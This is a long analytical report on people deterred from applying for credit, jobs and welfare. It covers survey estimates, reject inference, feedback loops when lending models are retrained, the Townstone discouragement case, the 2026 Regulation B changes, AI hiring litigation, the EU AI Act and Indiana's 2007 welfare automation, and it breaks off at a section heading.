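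Tanzi reported that about a third of people considering a car loan in the February 2025 survey expected a refusal, while Derby put the actual rejection rate at 14%. These figures cover different people, so the gap between them does not measure unfounded pessimism. The bank asks about expectations if someone sees more than a 5% chance of applying, but it can observe outcomes only for people who applied. If only the more confident people apply, expected rejection will exceed actual rejection even when everyone judges their own chances correctly.

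### Why surveys give different totals

Ladeira compares three US surveys and finds that between 13% and 18% of households were discouraged from applying in 2019. The New York Fed's survey is one of the three, but the Fed's own average for that year was 6.4%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of "discouraged". Suppose a woman gets a car loan and also wants a credit card, but does not apply for the card because she expects to be refused. The New York Fed's headline figure includes her as a successful applicant, since only people who applied for nothing can be counted as discouraged. Ladeira counts her as discouraged because she gave up on at least one type of credit. The New York Fed has the information to do the same, because it asks people who applied for some types of credit whether they needed any of the others.

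The choice of definition can change whether rejection or discouragement looks more common. More people are rejected than discouraged under the bank's definition, but under Ladeira's, discouragement was consistently more common from 2014 to 2021. This is despite Ladeira's count including partly granted requests as rejections, which the bank's does not.

The other two surveys come from the Federal Reserve in Washington. The Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years, asks families whether they thought of applying for credit at a particular place but changed their minds because they might be turned down. Someone who expected to be refused but never chose a lender might say no. The Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking questions individual adults every year, including young adults who live with their parents and have little credit history. These differences could explain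 some of the remaining gap, though nobody has given the same people all three surveys.

### Would lenders have approved them?

The surveys count people who expected a refusal, some of whom were right. To find out how many were wrong, Ladeira used the New York Fed's data from 2014 to February 2020 and looked only at credit cards, including requests for a higher limit.

Ladeira first fitted a model to people who had applied, about 20% of whom were refused. The model estimates each applicant's probability of approval from facts such as income, age, debt, home ownership and late payments. The survey does not include credit scores, so age stands in for the length of an applicant's credit history. Ladeira tested the model by repeatedly fitting it on half of the applicants and predicting results for the other half. Given one approved and one refused applicant, it ranked the approved one higher about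 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Discouraged people answered the same questions, so the model can also estimate their chances of approval. Since lenders refused 20% of applications, Ladeira set the cut-off for approval at the 20th percentile of predicted probabilities, which was 71%. This makes the model about as strict as the lenders. Of the discouraged borrowers, 44% were above the cut-off and count as people who would have got a card.

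The 44% is the share of discouraged borrowers whose predicted chance of approval is above the cut-off, not the share that lenders would be expected to approve. A person with a 65% chance counts as a refusal, although lenders would approve most people like her. Suppose that of 100 discouraged borrowers, the 44 above the cut-off have an average chance of 80% and the other 56 have an average chance of 50%. The expected number of approvals is then 35 plus 28, or 63.

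A more serious problem could make the true number lower. The model assigns discouraged people the same chances as applicants who gave the same answers, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey did not record. For example, the question about late payments covers only the past year, so the model leaves out a default from three years ago that both the person and the lender know about.

Suppose 100 applicants give identical survey answers, and 20 of them have an old default. Lenders approve 90% of those without an old default and 30% of those with one. The overall approval rate is then 78%, so the model gives everyone with these answers a 78% chance of approval. Now suppose 100 discouraged people give the same answers, but 60 of them have an old default. Their true average chance is 54%, but the model still gives them 78% and counts all 100 as people who would have got a card.

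Ladeira acknowledges that the model may omit things lenders consider. Adding whether a person had reached a credit card limit lowered the estimate only to about 40%. But the model also leaves out people's guesses about their own credit scores. Discouraged people tend to guess that their scores are low, and if they are mostly right, the estimate is too high.

Some independent evidence suggests that part of the pessimism is mistaken. Discouraged borrowers above the cut-off were about 6 percentage points more likely than similar approved applicants not to have checked their credit score or report in the previous two years, if ever. In April 2020 the three big US credit bureaus began offering free reports every week instead of every year. Among people with weaker number skills, the share who hadn't checked in two years then fell by about 10 percentage points relative to others. The pandemic began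 at almost the same time, though, and people who check their report may still decide not to apply.

Ladeira also estimates that mistaken discouragement reduced demand for credit by about 2.7% of all US credit card debt in 2018. Ladeira infers from the 67.7 million new cards that 8.4 million applications were never made, multiplies these by $6,240, the average amount approved borrowers obtained, to get $52.4 billion, and counts 44% of that as credit people could have had. This is a rough guess. Ladeira treats new cards as applications, which makes the number of missing applications too low, and compares the credit people could have obtained with the debt cardholders actually owe, although many borrow far less than their limit.

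### Older estimates, firms and race

Jappelli (1990) used the 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances and found that most discouraged borrowers would have been refused. The newer study suggests the same, since 56% of its discouraged borrowers were below the cut-off, although Ladeira presents the result as different. The studies differ on the size and importance of the minority who would have been approved.

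The studies also cover different markets. Jappelli looked at consumer borrowing in general, while the other study looked at credit cards, which are unsecured and don't require a large deposit or a house valuation. Lenders in 1983 relied less on automated scores. The share of borrowers who are mistakenly discouraged may have risen since then, but the two estimates can't establish this because they come from different surveys and methods.

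Ladeira reports that Cole and Sokolyk (2016) and Ferrando and Mulier (2022) likewise estimate that a considerable share of discouraged firms would have got loans. Ferrando and Mulier also found that fewer Belgian firms were discouraged after a law made applying easier, partly by requiring banks to explain the main terms of a loan clearly and briefly. Rostamkalaei, Riding and Saridakis (2024), in *Does financial knowledge affect borrower discouragement among various social categories?*, cite research by Cowling and colleagues in which a refusal lowered firms' expectations and made them more likely to be discouraged later.

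The evidence on race depends on what researchers hold constant. Ladeira compares discouraged people with applicants and finds that Hispanic and non-white people were about 2 points more likely to be discouraged than otherwise similar non-Hispanic white people. Women were about 3 points more likely than men. Both gaps disappeared among people who thought they had the same credit score. Rostamkalaei and colleagues used the Federal Reserve's household survey from 2017 to 2022 and found that race still predicted discouragement among people with similar financial knowledge.

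These findings are compatible, because people with the same financial knowledge can have very different credit scores. Although the gap disappears in Ladeira's comparison, one group may still lose more than another. If members of one group have lower scores, or think they do, more of them will decide not to apply. Holding the score constant removes that effect from the comparison, but those people are still missing from the lender's applicant pool.

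### Credit scores and AI

The credit score people thought they had predicted discouragement better than anything else Ladeira measured. People who put their score below 620 were about 28 percentage points more likely to be discouraged than those who guessed 620 to 679, while people who guessed above 760 were 22 points less likely. People who found the application process burdensome were only about 5 points more likely to be discouraged.

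When people don't apply for a loan because of a poor credit score, their discouragement is linked to automated screening in a broad sense, since a formula produces the score and people use it to predict how lenders will treat them. But this is weak evidence about AI. A person with a poor score might expect the same refusal from a human loan officer who reads the same credit report. A low score may also reflect real difficulty in repaying debts, which would worry any lender.

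The New York Fed's 2015 questionnaire has no question about who or what makes the decision. Someone who ticks "I did not think I would get approved" may be thinking of an AI model, a fixed cut-off or a hostile bank manager. The record share in February 2025 is therefore no evidence that AI was driving borrowers away. High interest rates and a cooling job market are simpler explanations.

AI could still weaken the link between a person's credit score and their chances of approval. Suppose a lender adopts a model that uses bank-account records and would approve many people who have a score of 600 but always pay their rent. Those people know only their score and what it meant the last time they applied. Until the lender tells them that its standards have changed, they may not apply, even though the model would approve them.

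### When automation brings borrowers in

Automation can also widen access to credit. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US small businesses loans during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, while the government carried the risk of default. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from financial technology companies that processed applications automatically, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased.

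The researchers attribute this to automation, which made small loans cheaper to process, let banks serve firms further away and removed some human bias. Because lenders faced no credit risk, they mostly automated paperwork, so the study is weak evidence about AI models that predict who will repay. It also measures loans, which depend on both who applies and whom the lender accepts. The researchers found that differences in how firms applied could not fully explain the results, so an increase in applications can be at most part of the explanation.

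Automation can also make applying much easier. Günsberg and Kuhnen (2026) studied Sortter, Finland's largest online loan marketplace, in *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World*. A person fills in one application, and about 20 lenders use machine-learning models to decide within a minute or two whether to make an offer. Applying leaves no mark on the person's credit record.

| Sortter, April 2019 to June 2024 | |
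|---|---|
| People who applied | 208,932 |
| Applications | 736,802 |
| Applications that led to an offer | 29% |
| People who got at least one offer | 54% |
| People who eventually took out a loan | 18% |

People applied three or four times each on average, which suggests that a refusal did not stop them when trying again took so little effort. But lenders took repeated applications as a sign of a risky borrower, so they made fewer offers to people who applied repeatedly, examined them more closely and charged them higher interest rates. A person who realised this might again hesitate to apply. Everyone in the data applied at least once, so the study cannot show how many people the marketplace drew in, or who still stayed away.

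Many US lenders offer a more limited form of this called prequalification. A borrower enters a few details, and the lender makes a soft inquiry, a check of the credit file that does not affect the borrower's score. The lender then says whether approval is likely. It usually makes the formal check, which can lower the score, only if the borrower applies.

In the extended Kon and Storey model, a borrower who rates her chance of approval at 10% faces an effective cost of $1,000 for an application that takes $100 worth of effort. If a prequalification check raises her estimate to 90%, that cost falls to about $111. The check helps only people who use it, and Ladeira suggests that discouraged borrowers often mistakenly believe that looking at their own credit file will lower their score. They might avoid the check, even though it is a soft inquiry, for the same reason they avoid applying.

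Prequalification can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups use a lender's prequalification check. The lender tells 800 people in group A and 400 in group B that approval is likely, and only they apply. If it approves 90% of applicants in each group, the impact ratio is 1.0. But 72% of group A's users of the check get a loan, compared with 36% of group B's. An auditor needs records of the checks as well as the applications to see this difference.

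### What lenders' models cannot learn

Lenders have long known that their repayment data are incomplete. They learn whether people repay only by lending to them, so the data used to train a model on past loans cover only people whom an earlier model or loan officer accepted. Reject inference is a set of methods for filling this gap by estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 700, and 630 of those repay. For the 300 it refused, the lender might estimate repayment from accepted applicants with similar files, then lower the estimate because it had reasons to refuse them. It might also look up how the refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. It can then train a new model on all 1,000 applicants.

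If another 400 people wanted a loan but did not apply, the new model contains no information about them. Reject inference cannot estimate their repayment, because the lender has no files on them. A survey such as the New York Fed's can provide some information about such people, because they answer the same questions as applicants.

The people who stay away can also change what a model learns about those who apply. Jappelli warned that lenders may adopt different screening rules because of who applies, as Rostamkalaei and colleagues note. Suppose 100 people have a score of 620, and 90 of them would repay a loan. The lender makes a profit if at least 88% repay, so it should lend to this group. But half of the 90 reliable people expect a refusal and stay away, while all 10 unreliable people apply. Now only 45 of the 55 applicants, or 82%, would repay, so the lender decides that a score of 620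 is too risky and raises its cut-off. The 45 reliable people who applied lose their chance of a loan. The other 45 would now be refused too, as they expected, but only because so many reliable people stayed away.

The opposite can happen if riskier people are more easily discouraged, as Han and colleagues found among US small businesses. The model then underestimates the risk of lending to people with low scores. This does little harm while the risky borrowers stay away, but the lender may lose money if it advertises for more customers.

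### How retraining can lose a group

Lenders update their models as new data arrive. If a model serves one group badly and its members stop applying, the next version has less data about them and may serve them worse.

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate how much each applicant can afford to repay a month. People in group A can afford $500 and people in group B can afford $700, but their files look the same because group B's extra income does not appear in them. The model must therefore give both groups the same estimate. It uses the average, as models trained to minimise squared error usually do. People in group B get offers too small to be useful, and after each round half of them stop applying.

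| Round | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Model's estimate | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | $540 | $40 | $160 | $64 |
| 2 | 800 | 100 | $522 | $22 | $178 | $40 |
| 3 | 800 | 50 | $512 | $12 | $188 | $22 |

The average error falls by almost two-thirds while the error for group B rises. When everyone in group B has gone, the estimate will be $500 and the average error will be zero. A manager who watches only the average would think the model was improving. Checking each group's error would reveal the problem in the first round, but once group B has left, the manager can no longer measure its error.

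Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analysed this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They proved that training for the lowest average error can widen the gap between groups over time and can make an initially fair model unfair. They proposed training the model to do well on the worst case among many mixes of people similar to the mix in the data. This gives more weight to people the model serves badly, without requiring the designer to know anyone's group.

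In the example, the most extreme version of this approach would set the estimate at $600, which is wrong by $100 for both groups. That raises the average error from $64 to $100 but cuts group B's error from $160 to $100, so fewer of its members may leave. However, group A's members would get offers larger than they can afford. In lending, that could lead to defaults, so a lender might do better to collect evidence of the income missing from group B's files.

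The method protects people only while enough of them remain in the data. If group B had never applied, the lender would have no reason in its data to choose any figure other than $500. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on a system that suggests words as people type, and it made minority users more satisfied. Their work shows how a lender could lose a group, but not that any lender has.

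In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Zhang, Khalili and colleagues later found that a group can shrink until it disappears even when the model has to satisfy a common fairness rule. The right rule depends on why people leave. Requiring equal approval rates, for example, may do little to keep borrowers who leave because their loans are too small.

Competition may help. *Emergent Specialization from Participation Dynamics and Multi-Learner Retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2024) models several services that retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service works best for them. Each group tends to settle with one service, and the overall result can be better than if only one service existed. In the lending example, people who leave the first lender might find a second one that attracts mostly group B and learns to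 offer them close to $700.

That requires the second lender to make different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same credit file and neither has data on the missing income, people in group B will get the same small offers wherever they apply. After a few attempts they may stop applying anywhere. A New York Fed survey might then count them as discouraged, but only if they report that they expected to be refused.

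## The Townstone case and the legal position of people who never apply

Someone who never applies for a loan has no refusal to contest, so a law that protected only applicants would leave them out. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, also protects prospective applicants by banning lenders from discouraging them from applying because of their race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. The best-known case under this ban concerned remarks on a radio show, not AI, but the regulator faced the questions of whether applications were missing and whether the lender was the reason, as anyone investigating an AI screen would.

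### What Townstone said on air

Townstone Financial was a Chicago mortgage lender with about ten employees. From at least 2014, it advertised through its own radio show and podcast, in which the hosts discussed mortgages and took listeners' questions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Townstone in July 2020. *CFPB v. Townstone Financial, Inc.* (2024), the ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, describes five passages from the show that the CFPB objected to.

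In January 2014, a caller from Markham, a mostly Black suburb, asked how he and his wife could improve their credit scores. A host told him to "keep those women in line over there in Markham" and added that people drive through the town fast and avoid eye contact. The same month, the hosts advised people selling or renting out homes to "take down the Confederate flag". In 2016, Townstone's owner, Barry Sturner, said the South Side of Chicago had a "hoodlum weekend" from Friday to Monday and that only the police kept it from becoming a war zone. In 2017, he called a downtown supermarket "Jungle Jewel" and described it as a scary place with customers from all over the world. Later that year, a host said that walking through the South Side at 3 a.m. would give the same rush as skydiving.

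The CFPB argued that these remarks would discourage Black listeners from applying, though none of them mentions refusing a loan to a Black borrower. Its original complaint, CFPB (2020), also alleged that Townstone put off people living elsewhere who might have bought homes in Black neighbourhoods.

### Inferring missing applications from other lenders

Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report the applicant's race, the property's location and the outcome for each application. The CFPB used these reports to compare Townstone with other lenders in the Chicago area, where about 17% of residents are Black. It alleged that from 2014 to 2017 Townstone received fewer applications from Black people than its peers did, and fewer for homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods and in neighbourhoods that were at least 80% Black.

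This method uses other lenders' applicants as a stand-in for the eligible pool, which nobody can observe. If a lender receives *N* applications in total, and its peers receive a share *p* of theirs from certain neighbourhoods, its expected number from those neighbourhoods is *N* × *p*. The shortfall is that number minus the number it received from them.

Townstone's shortfall was small in absolute terms. It received 876 applications in three years, and the number from majority-minority neighbourhoods was 31 below the CFPB's threshold, a gap equal to about 3.5% of all its applications. The counts come from *CFPB Vacatur Bid Sheds Light On Agency Decision-Making* (McElroy, 2025), an account by a lawyer who works for the lending industry.

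Suppose the threshold was 10%, or 88 applications, which would mean Townstone received 57. If each application had a 10% chance of coming from those neighbourhoods, a total that low would occur less than one time in 5,000. But the CFPB began its search with more than 22,000 companies, so a few lenders of Townstone's size could fall that far short by chance, even if none had discouraged anyone.

The comparison also assumes that the peers reach a similar public. Townstone got most of its business through AM radio, and much of it from repeat customers and referrals. McElroy reports that the CFPB wrote in an April 2018 memo that the station probably had few Black or Hispanic listeners. If, for example, half of Townstone's applications came through the show and 3% of those were for homes in the neighbourhoods in question, while the other half matched the 10% benchmark, the overall share would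 be 6.5%, or 57 of 876. The show's audience would then explain the entire shortfall, even if the remarks had put nobody off.

The remarks may themselves have shaped the audience, which weakens that explanation. Black listeners who heard the show in 2014 and disliked it could have changed stations, and by 2017 Townstone's advertising would have reached fewer of them. An investigator could compare the show's audience with that of other programmes on the same station to separate the two explanations. McElroy reports that when the CFPB's director asked about the station's audience, investigators replied that they had no information about it and had not looked into whether it could explain the shortfall.

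A peer comparison can miss deterrence if every lender in a city deters the same people, because each lender then looks normal beside the others. This matters more for AI screening than it did for Townstone, because lenders that buy the same tool may all deter the same people. A peer comparison can also exaggerate deterrence. People missing from one small lender's files may have borrowed from one of its peers, so a shortfall of 31 applications doesn't mean 31 people went without a mortgage.

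The CFPB did not name the peer lenders it compared Townstone with, so Townstone could not check whether they were of similar size, sold similar loans or advertised in similar places. Townstone's lawyers, the Pacific Legal Foundation (2022), called them "undisclosed alleged" peer lenders.

Townstone also paid a consumer testing firm to survey Black respondents about the show. None were offended, according to a March 2025 statement by the CFPB, which by then opposed its own case. The statement gives no sample size, and a person can find a remark inoffensive and still choose another lender. The CFPB also stressed that no customer had complained. But people who turn off a radio show and borrow elsewhere have little reason to contact a regulator, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was deterred.

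### The appeal, the settlement and the reversal

In February 2023 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case without deciding whether the remarks had deterred anyone. He reasoned that the Act bans discrimination against an "applicant" and defines an applicant as a person who applies, so it does not protect people who might have applied.

The Court of Appeals reversed that decision on 11 July 2024. It pointed out that Congress had authorised rules to prevent "circumvention or evasion" of the Act, and that the Act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", which includes what a lender does before an application arrives. In 1991 Congress had also required regulators to refer lenders to the Attorney General for a pattern of "discouraging or denying applications". The judges interpreted the statute without deferring to the CFPB's reading. They did not decide whether the claim was sound or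 whether the First Amendment protected Townstone's speech.

Townstone settled in November 2024, so neither question was answered. It agreed to pay $105,000 and to test its compliance with the Act, without admitting or denying the allegations. It closed by the end of the year.

In March 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB joined Townstone in asking the court to cancel the settlement and refund the penalty. Their *Parties' Joint Brief Responding to Coalition Amicus Brief Opposing Motion to Vacate* (2025) argued that the case rested on a statistical gap and 16 minutes of remarks from 78 hours of programming. It also argued that a gap in applications cannot by itself violate the Act, and that the CFPB had pursued Townstone because officials disliked the company's views.

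Fourteen non-profit groups opposed the request, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois denied it on 12 June 2025 (*Order*, 2025). The judge called the request unprecedented. He noted that both sides had settled voluntarily and that the CFPB had investigated and sued during President Trump's first term, not under a rival administration. The settlement remains in effect, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection v. Townstone Financial, Inc*.

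Much of what the public knows about the weakness of the evidence comes from this reversal. A government official summarised the CFPB's internal memos in a sworn declaration but did not publish them, and by then neither side wanted to defend the original case. But the criticism of the peer comparison does not depend on those memos, since a radio audience may differ from a city's population. The appeal ruling also stands, so courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin must accept that the Act covers people who have not yet applied.

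### How Regulation B changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B, included the ban on discouragement in 1975 because it considered the ban necessary to protect people from discrimination before they apply. The ban first covered only sex and marital status, and the Federal Reserve extended it to race and other characteristics in 1977. The CFPB still accepts this reasoning in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that narrows the ban. It gives the example of a lender with a sign offering credit only to people under 65. Without the ban, the lender would arguably not be discriminating illegally against older people who read the sign and leave.

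The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What can discourage | Statements, plus "acts or practices" under the official commentary | Only spoken or written words and images |
| Advertising to one group | Regulators could treat it as discouraging people left out | Does not count as discouraging people it was not meant for |
| Test | Would the statement discourage a reasonable person on a protected ground? | Does the lender know, or should it know, that a reasonable person would expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic? |
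| Neutral policies that harm one group more | Unlawful unless the lender had a good business reason and no less harmful alternative | Lawful under the Act unless the lender uses them as a deliberate proxy |

The change in the last row removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The revised discouragement ban is somewhat broader than the CFPB's description of it as limited to statements of intent to discriminate. A lender can break the rule without meaning to if it should have known how people would understand its words. Some lenders asked the CFPB to delete "or should know", but it declined.

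The rule also lists statements that lenders may make, such as expressing support for the local police or advising buyers to check a neighbourhood's crime figures. Critics noticed that these closely resemble Townstone's remarks. Under the new test, the CFPB would probably have lost its argument over the "Jungle Jewel" remark, because a listener could find it insulting without concluding that Townstone would refuse a loan or charge more for one.

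The CFPB mainly argues that regulators had stretched the ban to cover ordinary business decisions, such as where to open a branch or advertise, and that this made lenders afraid to speak. On disparate impact, it argues that the Act refers to discrimination, not effects, and that liability for unequal results pushes lenders to treat people differently by race. It also argues that an advertisement aimed at one group can hardly discourage people who never saw it. That is true, but those people may not know about the loan, and they are as absent from the lender's data as people who were discouraged. The CFPB acknowledges that the change may lead some consumers not to apply, and that elderly, minority and low-income people rely more on branches.

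The CFPB received about 64,500 comments. State attorneys general objected that a lender could now mock people for their race as long as it said nothing about its credit decisions. Another commenter pointed out that lenders who want to discriminate have an incentive to keep people from applying, because they do not have to report people who never apply as refusals. Other critics worried about algorithms that choose who sees an advertisement. The CFPB replied that a sign expressing a racial preference to the public would still be illegal, but this does not cover an online advertisement shown only to selected people.

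The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected that a ban on intentional discrimination may not be enough for complex lending models. It cited an online lender that claimed to use more than 10,000 potential variables, including some from applicants' behaviour on its website. With so many inputs, a model could disadvantage a group without anyone at the lender intending it to, and the rule's exception for deliberate proxies would not apply.

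### Court challenges and other laws

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule, arguing among other things that it conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB did not properly weigh its costs and benefits. The suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the rule. People can still argue in court that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

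The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact rule, but that would not undo the Court's decision. State law may cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and NCLC describes those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

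These laws do not necessarily help people who were deterred from applying. A state may ban a scoring model that rejects too many Black borrowers but have no rule covering those who did not apply because they expected to be rejected. Whether those borrowers can sue depends on how the state defines an applicant, the question on which the two courts in Townstone disagreed.

### Chatbots and automated prequalification

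Many lenders now use chatbots to answer questions before people apply. Suppose a woman types that she lives on welfare payments, and the chatbot replies that the lender does not approve people on welfare. Income from public assistance is a protected ground under the Act. The reply seems to fall within even the new ban, because it is a written statement directed at a possible applicant and would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal on that ground.

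The lender could object that none of its staff wrote or approved the reply. The dispute would then be about whether the lender should have known what its chatbot was likely to tell people. Its defence would be weak if it had received complaints about similar replies, and better if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and never seen one.

Subtler discouragement is harder to challenge legally. If a chatbot tells a man with a credit score of 600 that approval is unlikely, he may give up, but a credit score is not a protected characteristic. If the chatbot gave this answer to 60% of Black users and 30% of white users with the same finances, each answer would still look neutral, and only someone with access to many conversations could find the difference. Before July 2026, a regulator could have argued that this was a discouraging practice, but it would now probably have to show that the lender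 intended to treat the groups differently.

The deterrence measured in the hiring experiments falls into the same gap. A lender may put many people off by announcing that AI assesses every application, but the announcement gives nobody a reason to expect to be refused because of their race or sex.

An automated prequalification refusal has a clearer legal status. Under Regulation B's official commentary, a lender that evaluates a person's details, decides to decline and tells them so has treated the enquiry as an application, even if the person never filled in the full form. The lender must then send the notice that any refused applicant receives, which gives the reasons or explains how to get them.

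Yet that refusal can be missing from the data regulators use. Mortgage reporting rules don't require lenders to report prequalification requests, even those that Regulation B treats as applications. If a lender turns away 300 people at prequalification and 100 at the full application, its public record shows 100 refusals. A regulator comparing lenders would see only that this one receives few applications.

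### Job seekers who can prove they would have applied

Employment law also addresses discrimination that deters people from applying, such as a discriminatory sign on the door. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, only 13 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or Spanish-surnamed, although these groups made up about 9% of all its employees.

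Some of the workers who sought compensation had never applied for the driving jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that this did not automatically exclude them. It reasoned that if an employer put up a "Whites Only" sign, the victims would include people who read it and did not apply, because the law does not require a "futile gesture".

The Court set a demanding standard of proof. Once the government has shown that an employer discriminated systematically, a person who did not apply must prove that they would have applied if not for the discrimination. The employer can then try to show a lawful reason for not hiring them, such as a lack of qualifications or a shortage of vacancies. The Court sent the case back for hearings on individual workers.

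A person deterred by an AI screen would first need a finding that the employer discriminated, and the outcome data might not show discrimination because people like her stayed away. She would also need evidence that she wanted the job. A half-finished application or a message to a friend about the opening could help, so people who drop out partway may find it easier to prove their case than people who left no record of their interest. If she stayed away because she dislikes being judged by software, and not because of discrimination, she could not rely on *Teamsters*.

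*Dothard v. Rawlinson*, also decided in 1977, concerned Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that the two requirements together excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The state objected that the comparison should use people who had applied. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the application process "might itself not adequately reflect the actual potential applicant pool" because people who know they fall short may not apply.

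Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men want to be prison guards, and all of them know the height and weight requirements. About 590 of the women and 990 of the men meet the requirements, and only those people apply. They all pass, so the impact ratio among applicants is 1.0. Among everyone who wanted the job, it is about 0.6. The Court struck down the requirements as applied to women, although it let Alabama reserve some jobs in its maximum-security men's prisons for men.

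The comparison worked because the requirements were public and there were national figures on height and weight. Applicants rarely know the criteria an AI screen uses, and there are no national figures on how women and men would score. A plaintiff making the same argument about a video interview tool might need a court order to run the tool on people who never applied.

### What federal agencies still enforce

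The Uniform Guidelines put some of this into the federal rules on hiring. Section 4D covers employers who discourage applicants. It also allows for the opposite distortion, where a special recruitment drive attracts an unusual mix of candidates and makes a gap look worse than it is. If an employer keeps no data on its selection process, agencies may infer adverse impact when a group's share of the jobs is smaller than its share of the relevant labour market. Like the CFPB's comparison, this one uses an outside benchmark, but it does not need rival employers' records.

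Federal agencies have largely stopped using these tools. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as possible, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The proposal to rescind the Guidelines would also remove section 4D. The EEOC still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination, which covers job advertisements that express an unlawful preference for one race or sex. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact cases because Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. Agencies cannot repeal *Teamsters* and *Dothard* because they are Supreme Court rulings.

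The most closely watched private case about AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, does not test either ruling, because the plaintiff did apply. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

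In May 2025 the judge allowed other people to join the part of the case about age discrimination. The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied an employment recommendation. It could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. But it excludes everyone who did not apply. A 55-year-old who stopped applying after 20 rejections could join because of those rejections, but not because of the jobs she then decided not to apply for.

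### The EU's assessment before use

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system, so the duty applies before anyone has been accepted or rejected. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority of the results.

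The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, and companies that use it to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though the Act classes their hiring tools as high-risk. A city that screens job applicants with AI would have to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software usually would not.

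Article 27 refers to people "likely to be affected" and does not limit this to applicants. A bank could therefore list people who may not apply because they cannot provide the digital records its model requires, and if it left them out, a supervisor could ask why. But the article does not require the bank to estimate how many such people there are, or to count afterwards how many applied. The assessment is a prediction, and a bank that has never measured its eligible pool would have little to base it on.

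The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank or public body can record how many people from each group apply under its existing process, which would give it a baseline for comparison once the AI system is in use.

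## Indiana's automated welfare offices

When Indiana automated its welfare offices in 2007, it already had monthly records of who received benefits in each county. Economists later used these records to estimate how many people went without benefits because of the change. The automation affected three programmes for people on low incomes: food assistance (SNAP, formerly food stamps), cash assistance for families with children (TANF) and health insurance (Medicaid).

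### From caseworkers to call centres

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes a plan to let people apply online or through a call centre without having to meet a caseworker, and to have staff process cases centrally instead of in county offices. The governor had called the old system "America's worst welfare system", and officials feared that close relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud.

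According to Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), before automation each caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the application. The new system split cases into tasks in a computerised queue, so applicants spoke to a different operator each time they called. The call centres soon fell behind and left tens of thousands of calls unanswered.

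IBM wanted every record scanned, so people had to resubmit documents that the old offices held only on paper. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 were lost by early 2009. A single missing document could lead to a denial. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices they sent did not explain what was wrong.

*caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes some of the people affected. A nun lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate" because she missed an interview. She was playing the church organ that day and had repeatedly tried to reschedule. An 80-year-old woman lost Medicaid because she did not call the eligibility hotline while she was in hospital with heart failure.

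Indiana's system automated casework but did not use machine learning to predict who was eligible, and the state kept the final decision. As in Indiana, people using a present-day system that relies on AI to read uploaded payslips and answer questions would apply remotely, without a caseworker who knows them, and would depend on the system to read their documents correctly. AI could fix some of Indiana's problems, for example by telling an applicant at once that a page is unreadable. It would not help if the agency still treated a missing page as a refusal to cooperate.

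### Comparing counties

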